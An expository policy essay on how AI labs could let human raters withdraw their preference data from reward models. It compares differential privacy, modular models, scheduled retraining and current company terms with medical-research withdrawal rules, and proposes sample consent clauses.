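Cho and Sun applied differential privacy to individual comparisons rather than to everything a rater contributed. Their reward model predicted 59.4% of test choices correctly at ε = 1, compared with about 52% for a policy trained privately with DPO. Weakening the privacy guarantee to ε = 2 raised the reward model's accuracy only to 59.7%. They attribute the plateau to training only a final layer on top of a fixed language model.

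### Can a limit on influence replace removal?

Bourtoule and colleagues argue that differential privacy does not amount to unlearning, because unlearning requires a person's data to have no influence on the model, whereas differential privacy permits a little. Setting ε, the limit on that influence, to zero would stop the model from learning anything. Liu presents the opposite intuition, that there is nothing to unlearn if nobody can reliably tell whether the model used a person's data.

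For one ordinary rater and a small ε, the second view is reasonable. With ε at 0.1, retraining would make little difference that she or anyone else could notice. Such a limit would also be good evidence that the model is anonymous with respect to her, in which case EU law would not require the company to change it.

The argument weakens when many raters withdraw together. If 100 withdraw, an ε of 0.1 for each becomes 10 for the group, which allows the probability of a given training result to change by a factor of about 22,000. Each new reward model trained on a rater's comparisons also uses more of her allowance. When she withdraws, the company still has to delete her records and leave her out of later training.

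Differential privacy limits how much any one rater's data can influence the model, but this doesn't help a rater who objects to the company using her work at all. The company still learns what raters prefer in general, and she may object to that even if her own contribution is hidden. The company also chooses the limit, ε, before she knows what the model will do, so a loose limit such as ε = 8 gives her little reason to accept it in place of removal.

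### Keeping contributions in detachable parts

Another approach is to store what a model learns from each source in a separate, removable part. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model this way in *FlexOlmo*. Each data owner starts with the same public model, freezes it, and trains an extra module on its own data. The finished system combines the modules, and a component called a router chooses which of them process each piece of text. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's module and its entry in the router.

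When Shi and colleagues removed a module trained on news, the system got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks hardly changed. In a version with four datasets, the modular system averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. A model trained on all the same data without restrictions scored 51.5, using about twice the computation.

Removal is not quite complete if the developer uses an optional last step that adjusts the router. That step trains on public documents chosen because they resemble each owner's private data, so the other router entries may keep a faint trace of a deleted dataset. The developer could repeat the step after each removal or skip it, though skipping it lowered the average score from 47.8 to 46.7.

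These modules are far too big to train on one rater's data. Each has about 4 billion weights and was trained on 50 billion tokens, roughly 370,000 times as much text as one rater's 67 comparisons of 2,000 tokens each. A lab could instead train a module on all the data from one vendor, which would help if its contract with that vendor ended. If a single rater withdrew, the lab would have to retrain the vendor's module, as it would with a shard.

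A personalised reward model can have much smaller parts. It might add an adjustment for each rater to a shared score, using a short list of numbers learned from that rater's choices. Deleting a rater's numbers removes the adjustment, but if the developer trained the adjustments and the shared score together, the rater's choices also shaped the shared score.

To make removal complete, the developer could train the shared part without these raters, freeze it, and fit each rater's numbers only to that rater's comparisons. Averaging everyone's numbers would give a general reward model, which the developer could recalculate almost instantly after a withdrawal. But 67 comparisons support only a crude estimate. If a rater chose style A in all seven of her comparisons on a rare topic, the Bradley-Terry formula would give her an infinite score gap unless the developer penalised large values. Her numbers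 would also form a compact profile of her preferences, more revealing than anything in an ordinary reward model.

A policy trained on these scores would still need retraining. The developer can avoid that by leaving the policy unchanged and using the reward model when a user asks a question. Cho and Sun have a public language model write several responses and use the reward model to pick one, so replacing the reward model changes the product at once. In one example, a user asked for a company founder's phone number, and the system picked an invented number when it had two or four responses to choose from but a refusal when it had eight or more. Writing eight responses takes about eight times as much computation as writing one, and this applies to every question.

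### Waiting before training and retraining on a schedule

A waiting period between collection and training lets raters change their minds while removal is still easy. Suppose a lab finishes collecting comparisons on 1 March and starts training on 1 April. If a rater withdraws on 20 March, the lab deletes her comparisons and no model is trained on them. The lab only needs to check its list of withdrawals just before training begins.

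The main drawback of waiting for withdrawals before training is delay, especially if the lab collects comparisons in rounds. With fourteen rounds, as for Llama 2, waiting four weeks after each would add 56 weeks. The lab could instead train temporary models on fresh comparisons, use them only to produce responses for the next round, and then delete them. After one wait at the end, it would train the model for release, starting from a model that had not been trained on any of the comparisons. Raters who withdrew by then would still have influenced which responses other people saw, but no released model would have been trained on their choices.

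Waiting to train on the data helps someone who regrets taking part or notices a privacy setting the following week, but not someone who objects two years later, when the company sells its model to a new kind of customer.

Companies can handle later withdrawals by retraining on a schedule. Liu points out that many already retrain periodically to stay competitive and could satisfy a batch of withdrawal requests each time. Policymakers could require this and set deadlines that companies can afford to meet. Retraining costs about the same whether five people have withdrawn or 500. Batching also removes most of the reason for sharding, since 50 withdrawals would affect nearly every shard.

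How often a lab retrains matters if the model contains personal data, because the GDPR then allows at most three months to act on a request, even with the extension that CNIL accepts for retraining. Suppose a lab retrains every three months and takes two weeks to train and test each model. A rater who withdraws the day after training starts would wait three and a half months for the next model. Retraining every two months would cut the longest wait to two and a half months.

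Each retrain also has to start from a model that the withdrawn data never influenced, rather than from the previous release. Keeping a copy of that model takes little storage, about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion weights, but the lab has to repeat every later stage of training. It also has to retire the old versions, including any that business customers have built products on.

### Keeping the link between a person and her ratings

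A schedule works only if the lab can still tell which rater made each comparison. But the GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and a leaked file with rater IDs would expose all of a person's choices together.

According to CNIL, the French data protection authority, an organisation does not have to keep identifying data in a dataset solely so that people can withdraw consent later, provided it told them this before they agreed. For example, it could tell them when it will no longer be able to erase data stored in the model. An organisation that cannot identify people also does not have to keep its training data just to answer their requests.

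Removing the IDs is sensible when it makes the data truly anonymous. Keeping thousands of profiles for years, in case a few people withdraw, could do raters more harm than good.

CNIL's approach is less convincing when the comparisons contain prompts or written reasons that could still identify someone. Anyone who recognised a rater's words could identify her, while the company could say it had no way to find her rows. The right to withdraw consent also exists so that people can change their minds. Under CNIL's approach, a company can make withdrawal ineffective for past ratings by choosing a particular file format, and it benefits from doing so.

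CNIL's exception also covers only identifiers kept solely for this purpose. Labs and vendors often need rater IDs to pay raters or to catch those who click at random. While they hold the IDs for those reasons, they can also use them to honour a withdrawal.

A lab could also keep a way to find a rater's comparisons if she withdraws, without being able to group them before then. The vendor would give her a long random code and attach to each of her comparisons a hash of that code combined with the comparison's number. The lab would see 67 unrelated strings. If she withdrew, she would give the lab her code, and the lab would hash it with every comparison number in the dataset and delete the rows whose hashes matched. Until then, the lab could not use the hashes to sort raters into shards, apply rater-level differential privacy or spot careless annotators, so the vendor would have to do any such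 work first. If she lost the code and the vendor had not kept a copy, nobody could use the hashes to find her ratings.

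## What do existing agreements promise people who withdraw?

Most agreements let people stop supplying data, and some promise to leave stored data out of future training. But chatbot companies often make an exception for ratings, so a user who has opted out of training can still supply training data by clicking a rating button. Anthropic states that models it has already trained keep what they learned from a user's chats. In its public explanation of training, OpenAI does not promise to change such models.

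### What one click sends

When someone rates a response from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, along with any custom styles and preferences, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. It leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, except for anything copied into the chat. A user who asks about a medical test and then clicks thumbs up because the last answer was well laid out also submits the earlier medical questions.

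The five-year period dates from a 2025 revision, which Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* first scheduled for 28 September and then moved to 8 October. If a user deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?*. The separate rule for feedback suggests that deleting a chat does not remove the copy stored with a rating, but Anthropic does not say so explicitly.

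According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation when a ChatGPT user rates a response. That page gives no retention period for ratings. In the Playground, where developers try out OpenAI's models, OpenAI states that a developer who gives a thumbs down can choose whether to share the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

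Under its 2025 privacy notice for the Gemini app, Google kept chats seen by human reviewers, along with related feedback, for up to three years and disconnected them from the user's account. Deleting a chat from the account did not delete the reviewed copy.

### Opting out of training does not cover ratings

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective 8 October 2025, the company trains on conversations that users have rated, even if those users have opted out of training. OpenAI makes the same exception to its opt-out. Anthropic's terms also let it use feedback "however we choose".

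The exception also applies to business accounts. Anthropic does not train on its business customers' conversations by default, but it may train on one if someone clicks the feedback button, and it keeps that conversation for up to five years. An employee could therefore send a work conversation for training even if their employer had chosen not to share any.

ChatGPT's feedback form carries a small notice that OpenAI may train on the current chat, but the notice is a weak basis for assuming that users who turned training off have changed their minds. The case for treating ratings differently is still reasonable. Users choose to click the button, the notice can inform them when they do, and a thumbs down is of little use to a developer who cannot see what the user disliked.

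The two companies' opt-outs also differ for older conversations. Anthropic promises to leave both previous and new chats out of future training, whereas OpenAI promises this only for new ones. To keep old chats out of future training, a ChatGPT user would have to delete them as well as change the setting. Even that might not be enough, because OpenAI does not promise to delete data that it has already de-identified for training.

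OpenAI's permission to use feedback depends partly on where the user lives. The *Europe Terms of Use* allow it to use feedback to provide, maintain, develop and improve its services. Its general terms, effective 1 January 2026, allow use without restriction, according to ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Both would allow OpenAI to train a reward model for ChatGPT, but the European terms would give it less room to sell a collection of ratings to another company.

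### Finding a rating after removing the name

Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, which makes a rating harder to find if the user withdraws. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised not to re-identify such data, with different exceptions. The 18 May 2026 version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* allows re-identification where the law requires it. ConductAtlas records that Anthropic's policy of 8 July allows it where the law permits. Either exception could allow re-identification to fulfil a valid erasure request, but neither company promises to keep the information it would need to carry one out.

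Removing a user's name from their data is not always permanent. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also provides for separating user IDs from conversations that its systems flag as possible violations, but the company reserves the right to reconnect a conversation with its author and enforce its rules. The policy has no equivalent provision for reconnecting a rating with a user who wants to withdraw it.

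That January policy listed consent as a legal basis for training on feedback. The July version still lists consent for model training but no longer explicitly ties it to feedback. Its example of withdrawing consent is a user disconnecting a health app in the settings. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so a rater, who consented with a single click, needs a similarly easy way to withdraw. Anthropic updated the policy again on 10 September, but ConductAtlas found that the changes mainly concerned residents of South Korea.

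### What happens to trained models

Anthropic is unusually direct in telling users that opting out won't remove their data from models it has already trained or from training runs under way. It says this about chats and coding sessions and doesn't mention ratings separately, but users should probably expect the same for ratings.

Leaving finished models unchanged fits one reading of the GDPR. The exception for training runs already under way is harder to justify when the legal basis is consent, because a European user's consent does not cover training after she withdraws. A company would want the exception because interrupting a large run is expensive, but it could skip her remaining records without restarting the run.

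OpenAI's May policy promised to remove deleted personal data from its systems within 30 days, except data it had to keep for legal or security reasons and data already de-identified for training. Under the same policy, OpenAI kept an audit record of each erasure request to verify that it had complied. The record could help a regulator, but it stays with OpenAI and concerns the request rather than the contents of any model. ConductAtlas dates the current US version of the policy to 10 September.

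Procedures for people whose data appears in a model's answers will be of little help to a rater. Anthropic has a separate process for personal data in its training material, aimed mainly at people whose information came from public websites, and asks them for details such as the prompt they used and a screenshot of the response containing their data. A rater can't provide a screenshot that shows the effect of a thumbs up.

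### What paid raters sign

The January version of Anthropic's policy lists both users and crowd workers as sources of training data, but the opt-out in brackets mentions only users. Paid raters have to check their agreement with the vendor or platform for a right to withdraw. Most vendors do not publish their contracts with annotators, so it is hard to know how many include one.

Public agreements for online work tend to focus on ownership. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, has long treated workers' output as "work made for hire". All rights pass to the customer once the worker finishes the task. She can stop accepting tasks at any time, but the contract gives her no control over the answers she has already sold.

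This arrangement suits a vendor whose customers want comparisons that nobody can later reclaim. It also reflects a practical difficulty, since a vendor cannot honestly promise that a lab will delete its copy unless the lab has agreed to. But even if a European rater sells every ownership right in a written explanation of her choice, she can still be entitled under privacy law to ask for its erasure.

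### What happens to copies of open datasets

Publishers usually release open datasets under licences they cannot revoke. Kirk and colleagues released the text that people wrote for PRISM under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, released its conversations and rankings in 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let anyone copy, change and redistribute the data, and people who follow the terms can keep doing so even if the publisher takes down the original.

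Both datasets include pseudonymous user IDs, so the publishers could remove a volunteer's rows from the hosted version if she could tell them which ID was hers. If she withdraws a year after the release, that may be all the publishers can do.

Arena's operators have long warned visitors that their conversations may become public. In 2025 they added to the site's notice that they would also share conversations with the companies whose models answered. A visitor's vote can therefore reach a model developer directly as well as through a public dataset, and removing the vote from the dataset would not affect the developer's copy.

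The Creative Commons licence covers copyright and expressly excludes privacy rights, so raters keep those rights when their ratings are released under it. A European company that downloads identifiable ratings may therefore have to answer an erasure request itself, although the rater would first have to find out that the company had them.

LMSYS, the group that started Arena, used a stricter licence for another dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which it released in 2023. The dataset contains one million chatbot conversations without preference votes. Anyone who wanted the data had to agree to delete all or part of it if LMSYS told them to, and to confirm the deletion in writing. The people in the conversations had no right to make LMSYS use this power. Still, a publisher can use a licence like this to share data widely and keep a way to recall it, but other people cannot freely pass the data on, which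 makes it less useful for open research.

### Withdrawal from UK Biobank

Medical researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades. UK Biobank holds health data and biological samples from about 500,000 volunteers for use by scientists around the world. Under its ethics framework, volunteers can choose from three levels of withdrawal.

If a participant chooses "no further contact," UK Biobank stops writing to her but keeps collecting information from her health records and using everything it holds.

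**No further access.** It also stops collecting new information about her. Researchers can still use her existing data and samples.

If a participant chooses "no further use", UK Biobank stops making her data and samples available for research and destroys her samples where it can trace them. It keeps limited records for administration and audit, such as proof that she consented and later withdrew.

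The levels of withdrawal match different reasons for leaving. Someone who is tired of letters may be happy for research on her blood sample to continue, but if there were only one withdrawal option, she would have to either keep receiving the letters or end the research. UK Biobank also sends researchers lists of participants who have withdrawn, so that they can remove those people from their own copies of the data before starting new analyses.

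Even the third level of withdrawal does not remove a participant's data from completed analyses. Hundreds of teams may have published results that include her, and UK Biobank considers it impossible to remove her data from those results.

### Why clinical trials keep the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter rule for trials of drugs and medical devices. Under its guidance, a patient can leave at any time, but the data collected before she left must stay in the trial's database, and the consent form cannot include an option to remove it. Researchers need her permission to keep following her health through her medical records, but not to consult public sources such as death records.

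Deleting the data of patients who withdraw can distort a trial's results, since patients often leave because of how the treatment affected them. Suppose 30 of 100 patients on a new drug develop severe nausea and 20 of those 30 withdraw. If the researchers deleted their data, they would report nausea in 10 of 80 patients, or 12.5% instead of 30%. Doctors would then prescribe the drug based on a false figure.

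US rules are more flexible for research outside the FDA's authority. Guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections allows researchers to keep data they have already collected or agree to destroy it. The FDA's stricter rule therefore depends on the risk that missing data would distort evidence about medical products.

### The promises compared

| Agreement | Future collection | Stored records | Future training or analysis | Existing models or results | Proof |
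|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude ratings, Anthropic | User can stop rating | Kept up to 5 years without the user ID | Allowed after opting out | Chats stay in trained models; ratings not mentioned separately | None described |
| ChatGPT ratings, OpenAI | User can stop rating | Deletion may not cover de-identified data | Allowed after opting out | No promise to change them | OpenAI keeps a record of the erasure request |
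| Gemini chats, Google (2025) | User can stop using the app | Reviewed chats kept up to 3 years | Deleting a chat does not recall a reviewed copy | No promise to change them | None described |
| Mechanical Turk tasks | Worker can stop | Belong to the customer | Customer decides | Customer decides | None described |
| PRISM and OpenAssistant | Collection has ended | Publisher can edit only its own copy | Licence lets others keep using their copies | No promise to change them | None for outside copies |
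| UK Biobank, no further use | Stops | Limited records kept for audit | Stops | Completed analyses stand | Researchers receive lists of people who withdrew |
| FDA-regulated trial | Stops unless the patient agrees to follow-up | Must be kept | Continues within the trial | Results stand | Retained data open to FDA inspection |

### Is a reward model like a completed study?

A developer could cite UK Biobank to argue that a trained reward model is a completed analysis. The closest medical parallel is a polygenic score, a formula that estimates someone's risk of disease from many small genetic differences. Researchers estimate the weight of each difference from volunteers' data, and doctors can apply the formula to new patients. If a volunteer chooses "no further use", the researchers leave her out of the next formula but do not have to recalculate the old one. A reward model also has weights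 fitted to people's data and scores cases that those people never saw.

The comparison with drug trials is therefore better than it first appears. A model's continued use does not by itself undermine it, because drugs also stay on sale long after the patients who tested them have left the trial.

But UK Biobank leaves old analyses alone largely because it cannot recall them. A developer controls its own reward model and can often retrain it in a few hours. It may also use the old model to train a new policy, which is harder to describe as leaving a finished result in place. The argument that recall is impractical is much stronger for model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, because the developer can no more recall those than UK Biobank can recall a journal article.

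The argument from clinical trials partly applies to preference data too. Raters who judge violent or abusive responses may withdraw because the work distresses them, and they may also have marked such responses as harmful most often. Deleting their ratings could make a model look safer than it is. A developer that has used these ratings as evidence of safety therefore has good reason to keep them in a restricted archive. The argument does not justify training the next product on them, because the FDA's rule protects the record of a trial's findings and does not give the drug company general permission to reuse a patient's data.

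## What should consent terms promise?

A company should make a separate promise about each place where a rating can end up. Each promise should come with a date and some evidence that the company has kept it. The company can honestly promise to stop collecting ratings, delete the stored ones, leave them out of later reward models and retire the old reward models. It can also promise to retrain the policy, at a cost, but not to recall copies that other people already hold.

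| Promise | Can the company keep it? | Evidence for the rater | Grounds for recommending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new collection | Deliverable | Dated receipt | EU law, where consent is the legal basis |
| Deletion of stored records by a date | Deliverable, if the company can find them | Number of records, names of datasets, recipients notified | EU law, where the right to erasure applies |
| Exclusion from every later reward model | Deliverable | Notice for each new model, with a file hash for auditors | EU law on consent; low cost of checking a list |
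| Retirement of old reward models by a date | Deliverable | Version number and last day of use | Low cost of retraining; judgement, because the law is unsettled |
| Retraining of the policy | Deliverable at a cost | Name of the new version and the day it replaced the old one | Judgement, unless the policy contains the rater's personal data |
| Recall of released or distilled models | Not deliverable today for copies outside the company | Public notice and a list of recipients contacted | Technical evidence |

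### Sample clauses

In its sample consent wording for AI studies, the University of Kentucky promises participants that withdrawing won't affect their care or pay, but warns that once the research team has trained on their data, "it may not be possible to withdraw or remove it". The promise about pay is worth copying. The warning is too vague for preference data, because a company can delete stored ratings and usually retrain a reward model cheaply. Before they start, raters need to know which models their ratings will keep influencing and for how long. *Sharing and Safeguarding Pediatric Data* recommends explaining the limits of withdrawal when people first consent.

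Stopping work and withdrawing past ratings are different decisions. CCMO, the Dutch committee for research on human subjects, separates them in its template for study participants, as it explains in CCMO's *Questions and answers on the data section*. Many raters can make only the first choice. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) quotes the terms of Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, under which users need not complete any minimum number of tasks. That lets them leave, but gives them no control over finished work. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes a volunteer moderator who did not regard her continued work as consent to AI training, but could avoid the training only by giving up the work. A company should offer both choices:

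> You can stop giving ratings at any time. You can also ask us to stop using your past ratings, even if you keep rating. Each choice takes one click, is free and will not make your service worse.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) give the example of a music festival that breaches the regulation by collecting consent with one click but making people phone a call centre in office hours to withdraw it.

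For stored records, the company should set a deadline and list what it will keep:

> We will delete your ratings and written reasons from our working files within one month. Backup copies will expire within another 60 days. We will keep our payment records and a note of your request.

The company also needs to keep the rater's number on a list of withdrawals so that her ratings don't return with a restored backup or the vendor's next delivery. It should use the list only for this purpose.

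The next clause covers future training:

> Before we train any new reward model, we will check the list of withdrawals and leave your ratings out. We will do the same for any chatbot that we train directly on ratings.

*Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* proposes a similar minimum for medical AI that assesses faces: until unlearning is practical, consent forms should guarantee removal from future retraining and disclose what remains. The paper would give this right to the raters whose judgements become training labels as well as to the people in the photographs.

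An individual rater cannot check such a promise herself, so the company needs to keep records that an auditor can check. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) recommends that hospitals buying AI require a list of the training data with its consent status, a link from each dataset to the models trained on it, and logs that nobody can rewrite. The company could keep the same kinds of records for preference comparisons and send the rater a summary.

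Old reward models need a clause of their own, because a lab could otherwise delete every rating and go on training chatbots with the scores:

> Reward models trained on your ratings may stay in use for up to three months. After that, we will not use them to train chatbots or choose training data. We may keep a locked copy for audits.

Promising to retire a model is different from promising to delete it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 under that commitment in January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A company with such a policy could promise raters to stop using an old model, but not to delete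 it. It would also have to decide whether a reward model counts as a model deployed for significant internal use.

Companies can delete models when they choose to. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that the facial-recognition company deleted about three million photos of OkCupid users and the models it had trained on them. Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC in April 2026, some 12 years after receiving the photos. A certificate is more than most raters get today, but it is still the company's own account of what it did.

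The clause on chatbots should commit the company only to what a clean retrain can achieve:

> Our current chatbot will keep what it learned from your ratings until we replace it, which will take up to nine months. We will train the replacement from a version that never learned from your ratings. The replacement may still prefer many answers that you preferred.

The last sentence matters because removing data does not guarantee different outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something like Mickey Mouse, because he appears in holiday photographs that people took and licensed themselves. Likewise, a chatbot retrained without one rater's data will still have learned from everyone who agreed with her.

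The company should not offer to "unlearn" her ratings instead of retraining. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) concludes that researchers do not yet understand well how accurate most unlearning methods are or whether they can be certified. Porter and colleagues suggest that approximate methods may be inadequate when someone has withdrawn consent, and that the developer may then have to retrain or retire the model.

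The final clause admits what the company can't do:

> We cannot delete copies of our models that other people have downloaded, or models they have built from those copies. We will publish the new version and ask them to switch.

Asking people who hold earlier versions to delete or replace them is still worthwhile, and CNIL recommends encouraging them to do so. It also recommends announcing updates publicly so that those who made requests can see how far the company has complied.

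### One withdrawal from request to retrain

Suppose Marta, an annotator in Spain, judged 67 comparisons in July 2026. Her lab builds a new reward model every two months and takes two weeks to train and test it. It starts training a new chatbot every April and October, and each run takes about five weeks. The current chatbot came from the October run, so her ratings helped train both it and the current reward model.

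| Date in 2027 | What the lab does | What Marta receives |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Stops collecting her ratings and adds her number to the withdrawal list | Receipt naming the models that learned from her ratings |
| 28 February | Deletes her 67 comparisons and tells the vendor | Number deleted, datasets affected, recipients notified |
| 1 March | Checks the list and starts training a reward model without her | Nothing yet |
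| 15 March | Puts the new reward model into use and retires the old one | Both version numbers and the file hash |
| 1 April | Starts a new chatbot from a version that predates July 2026 | Nothing yet |
| 29 April | Lets the last backup expire | Confirmation |
| 6 May | Replaces the old chatbot | Final notice, including any released copies still in circulation |

The reward model changes 34 days after her request, and the chatbot changes after 86 days. If the chatbot contained her personal data, the lab would have to tell her by 9 March that it needed the two-month extension, and would have to finish by 9 May. Otherwise, the May date is a contractual promise, not a legal deadline.

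The timing of a withdrawal makes a large difference. If Marta had withdrawn on 2 March, after training had begun, the lab could have skipped her remaining comparisons, but the March reward model would already have learned from others. If the lab used that model for the April chatbot, her influence would last until November. The lab could avoid this with little extra compute by training another reward model without her comparisons just before the April run. A lab should therefore time its reward-model retraining to fit its chatbot schedule.

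### Why not promise complete removal?

Some raters will find these promises too weak, and a company might try to reassure them by promising to remove all their influence. It could not fully keep that promise, because retraining can't undo Marta's effect on which responses other raters saw. A company that had never released a model could come close, though, by retraining every model it ran.

An exaggerated promise can mislead people into sharing data they would otherwise withhold. In March 2026 the FTC settled a case against OkCupid and its affiliate Match over the photos that reached Clarifai. The agency alleged that OkCupid had shared them in breach of its own privacy policy. The proposed order bars both companies from misrepresenting the extent to which they collect, use or delete personal information. A lab that advertised full removal but only deleted files would risk a similar complaint.

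One objection is that this risk gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. A US company can largely do that. The OkCupid settlement carried no fine, and on the day it was announced, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms is seen as one of the "more extreme measures", according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. A rater should therefore not count on the agency to have a model destroyed. The terms would be fairer if they included a remedy, such as retiring the old reward model immediately if the lab misses its date.

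The promise must also hold when the company later changes its terms. The FTC has warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a quiet, retroactive amendment. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company needs new consent if its use of the data changes considerably. The simplest solution is a clause saying that the terms in force when a rater gave a rating continue to govern it unless she agrees to new ones.

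### Is it enough to delete the dataset?

A company could avoid false promises by applying withdrawal only to its stored files. Medical research offers precedents. *Qualitative thematic analysis of consent forms used in cancer genome sequencing* found 20 forms under which researchers would destroy a participant's samples but not remove data already in use. *Handling ethical, legal and social issues in birth cohort studies* found the same exception for analysed data, even at the strictest of three levels of withdrawal. Porter and colleagues note that people who opt out of the European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health records, block only future secondary uses of their data, partly because tracing the data's effect on trained models is difficult.

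Unlike a finished analysis, though, an old reward model can keep influencing new chatbots for years. The EDPB describes consent as "a reversible decision" that leaves people some control. It is hard to call Marta's consent reversible if withdrawing it changes a file but never affects the product.

The lab could reply that withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful under the GDPR, and that no court has decided whether the duty to erase extends to a model's weights. Both points are correct, so the case for retiring old reward models rests mainly on fairness and the low cost of replacing them.

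In *SAGES consensus recommendations on surgical video data use, structure, and exploration*, more than 80% of the surgeons who discussed using operation videos in AI agreed that data should be traceable so that patients can revoke their permission. But according to the recommendations, allowing revocation at any time could complicate data collection and slow progress. For reward models, scheduled retraining addresses much of this concern.

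### Why paid raters need a contractual right

Consent is a poor foundation for paid work, because an annotator who refuses may lose the job. The European Union accepted this reasoning in its Platform Work Directive. According to the preamble, people who work through digital platforms often cannot refuse or withdraw consent without harming their position, so platforms should not process their data on the basis of consent. The law firm Linklaters notes in *Platform Work Directive* that the ban also protects self-employed workers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024).

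The rule concerns the automated systems that platforms use to monitor and manage workers. It would apply to a vendor that is covered by the directive and scores its annotators automatically. It does not clearly cover a lab that trains a reward model on those annotators' ratings, although the argument about pressure applies to the lab as well.

A contractual right to withdraw would serve paid raters better. It would apply whatever the lab's legal basis for processing, and could cover an annotator in Kenya as well as one in Spain. The lab should not call it consent, because the EDPB considers it fundamentally unfair to tell people that processing depends on their consent while relying on another legal basis.

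The weakness is that vendors write the contracts. A vendor could leave the right out, or quietly stop offering work to anyone who used it. The lab is better placed to prevent this because it can refuse to buy ratings from vendors that don't offer the right. Its contract with the vendor should also let annotators enforce the promise directly against the lab, which holds the models. To make retaliation harder, a small privacy team could handle withdrawals without telling the managers who assign projects.

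Withdrawing should not cost a rater her pay:

> You keep everything we have paid you, and we will pay you for any work you have finished. Withdrawing will not affect the work we offer you.

Raters who withdraw should keep their pay, because they have still spent the time. A vendor might object that someone could do a week's work, collect the money and then withdraw the data. If Marta took five minutes over each comparison, her 67 comparisons would have cost about $156 at the lowest rate on Meta's project. If 2% of raters withdrew, the lab could replace their work by collecting about 2% more comparisons. Vendors can deal separately with people who click at random. Where the lab relies on consent, taking the money back would conflict with the EDPB's rule that people must be able to withdraw without detriment. Where it relies on another legal basis, the recommendation that raters keep their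 pay is a judgement about fairness.

### When a group withdraws together

Raters who share an objection may also share preferences, so if they withdraw together, the model can end up reflecting their preferences less. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 votes used to train the one-parameter reward model come from members of one community, who choose style B 80% of the time. Everyone else chooses style A 70% of the time. The last column uses the formula for the ideal policy, with β = 0.1.

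| Who withdraws | Votes for A and B | Predicted choice of A | Policy's responses in style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 600–400 | 60% | 1.7% |
| Half the community | 580–320 | 64% | 0.26% |
| The whole community | 560–240 | 70% | 0.02% |

The people who object to the chatbot end up with one that suits them even less. Porter and colleagues describe a more serious medical example of this problem, in which a system that unlearns one group's melanoma cases may become worse at diagnosing people with similar skin.

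Joint withdrawal can also give raters bargaining power. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, studied people who choose deletions to damage a model as much as possible. They proved that requesters who know the whole dataset can do more damage than people who act separately. In experiments with image classifiers, deletions chosen by estimating each record's value to the model were clearly more harmful than random ones. Real raters would rarely have that information or that aim, but the result explains why a developer that would barely notice one departure could worry about a "data strike".

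A lab should not refuse a withdrawal to keep its model representative, because that would make people's rights depend on how unusual their views were. It can test the new model on choices by community members who remain, and pay to recruit others. If half the community had left, counting each remaining member's votes twice would restore the 600–400 balance, but this would not work if everyone had left. It would also double the influence of each person who stayed, and the lab would need to know who belonged to the community, which may be sensitive information.

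Other people's withdrawals can also change whether a rater wants to withdraw. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine that Bob tests a model before its release, finds that it does not reveal his personal information, and leaves his data in. Others then have their data removed, and the final model reveals Bob's information. If the company allowed withdrawals only before release, Bob would have no recourse. Raters should therefore also be able to withdraw after each retraining.

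A more basic problem with complete removal is that it can expose the data of people who have not withdrawn. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct almost all the training data by having them request deletion, even with perfect retraining. The result does not show that ordinary reward models are this vulnerable, but it is still a good reason to process withdrawals in batches and to avoid giving outsiders access to the reward model both before and after each batch.

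### Who should get a stricter promise?

Most raters can reasonably wait for the next scheduled chatbot, but a lab could promise faster retraining to people who reveal sensitive views or supply an unusually large share of the data. Exposing someone's religion or politics does more harm, and CNIL already treats sensitivity as a reason to demand more of the developer. A rater who supplies a large share of the data is likely to have changed the model more, and the editing methods that need less computation than retraining are least accurate for her.

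*Ready2Unlearn* (2025) suggests that developers mark in advance the data likely to be revoked, then train the model so that this data will be easier to remove later. Managers largely decide which data to mark. The consent terms should disclose that choice to raters, because a manager might otherwise reserve easier removal for people who seem likely to sue.

A two-tier promise could also require the lab to profile its raters to find out who has sensitive views. The lab can avoid this by setting the terms by project, so that the stricter terms apply to everyone who rates answers about immigration, religion or health, whatever their opinions.

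The lab could count someone as a large contributor if they supplied at least 1% of all comparisons or 10% of those on any one topic. These figures are judgements, but the known datasets suggest that they would pick out the right people. Nobody in Meta's dataset would reach 1% of the total, but an average InstructGPT contractor and Anthropic's busiest early crowdworkers would. The topic threshold would protect someone who supplied seven of the 12 comparisons on a rare subject, even if her share of the whole dataset was tiny.
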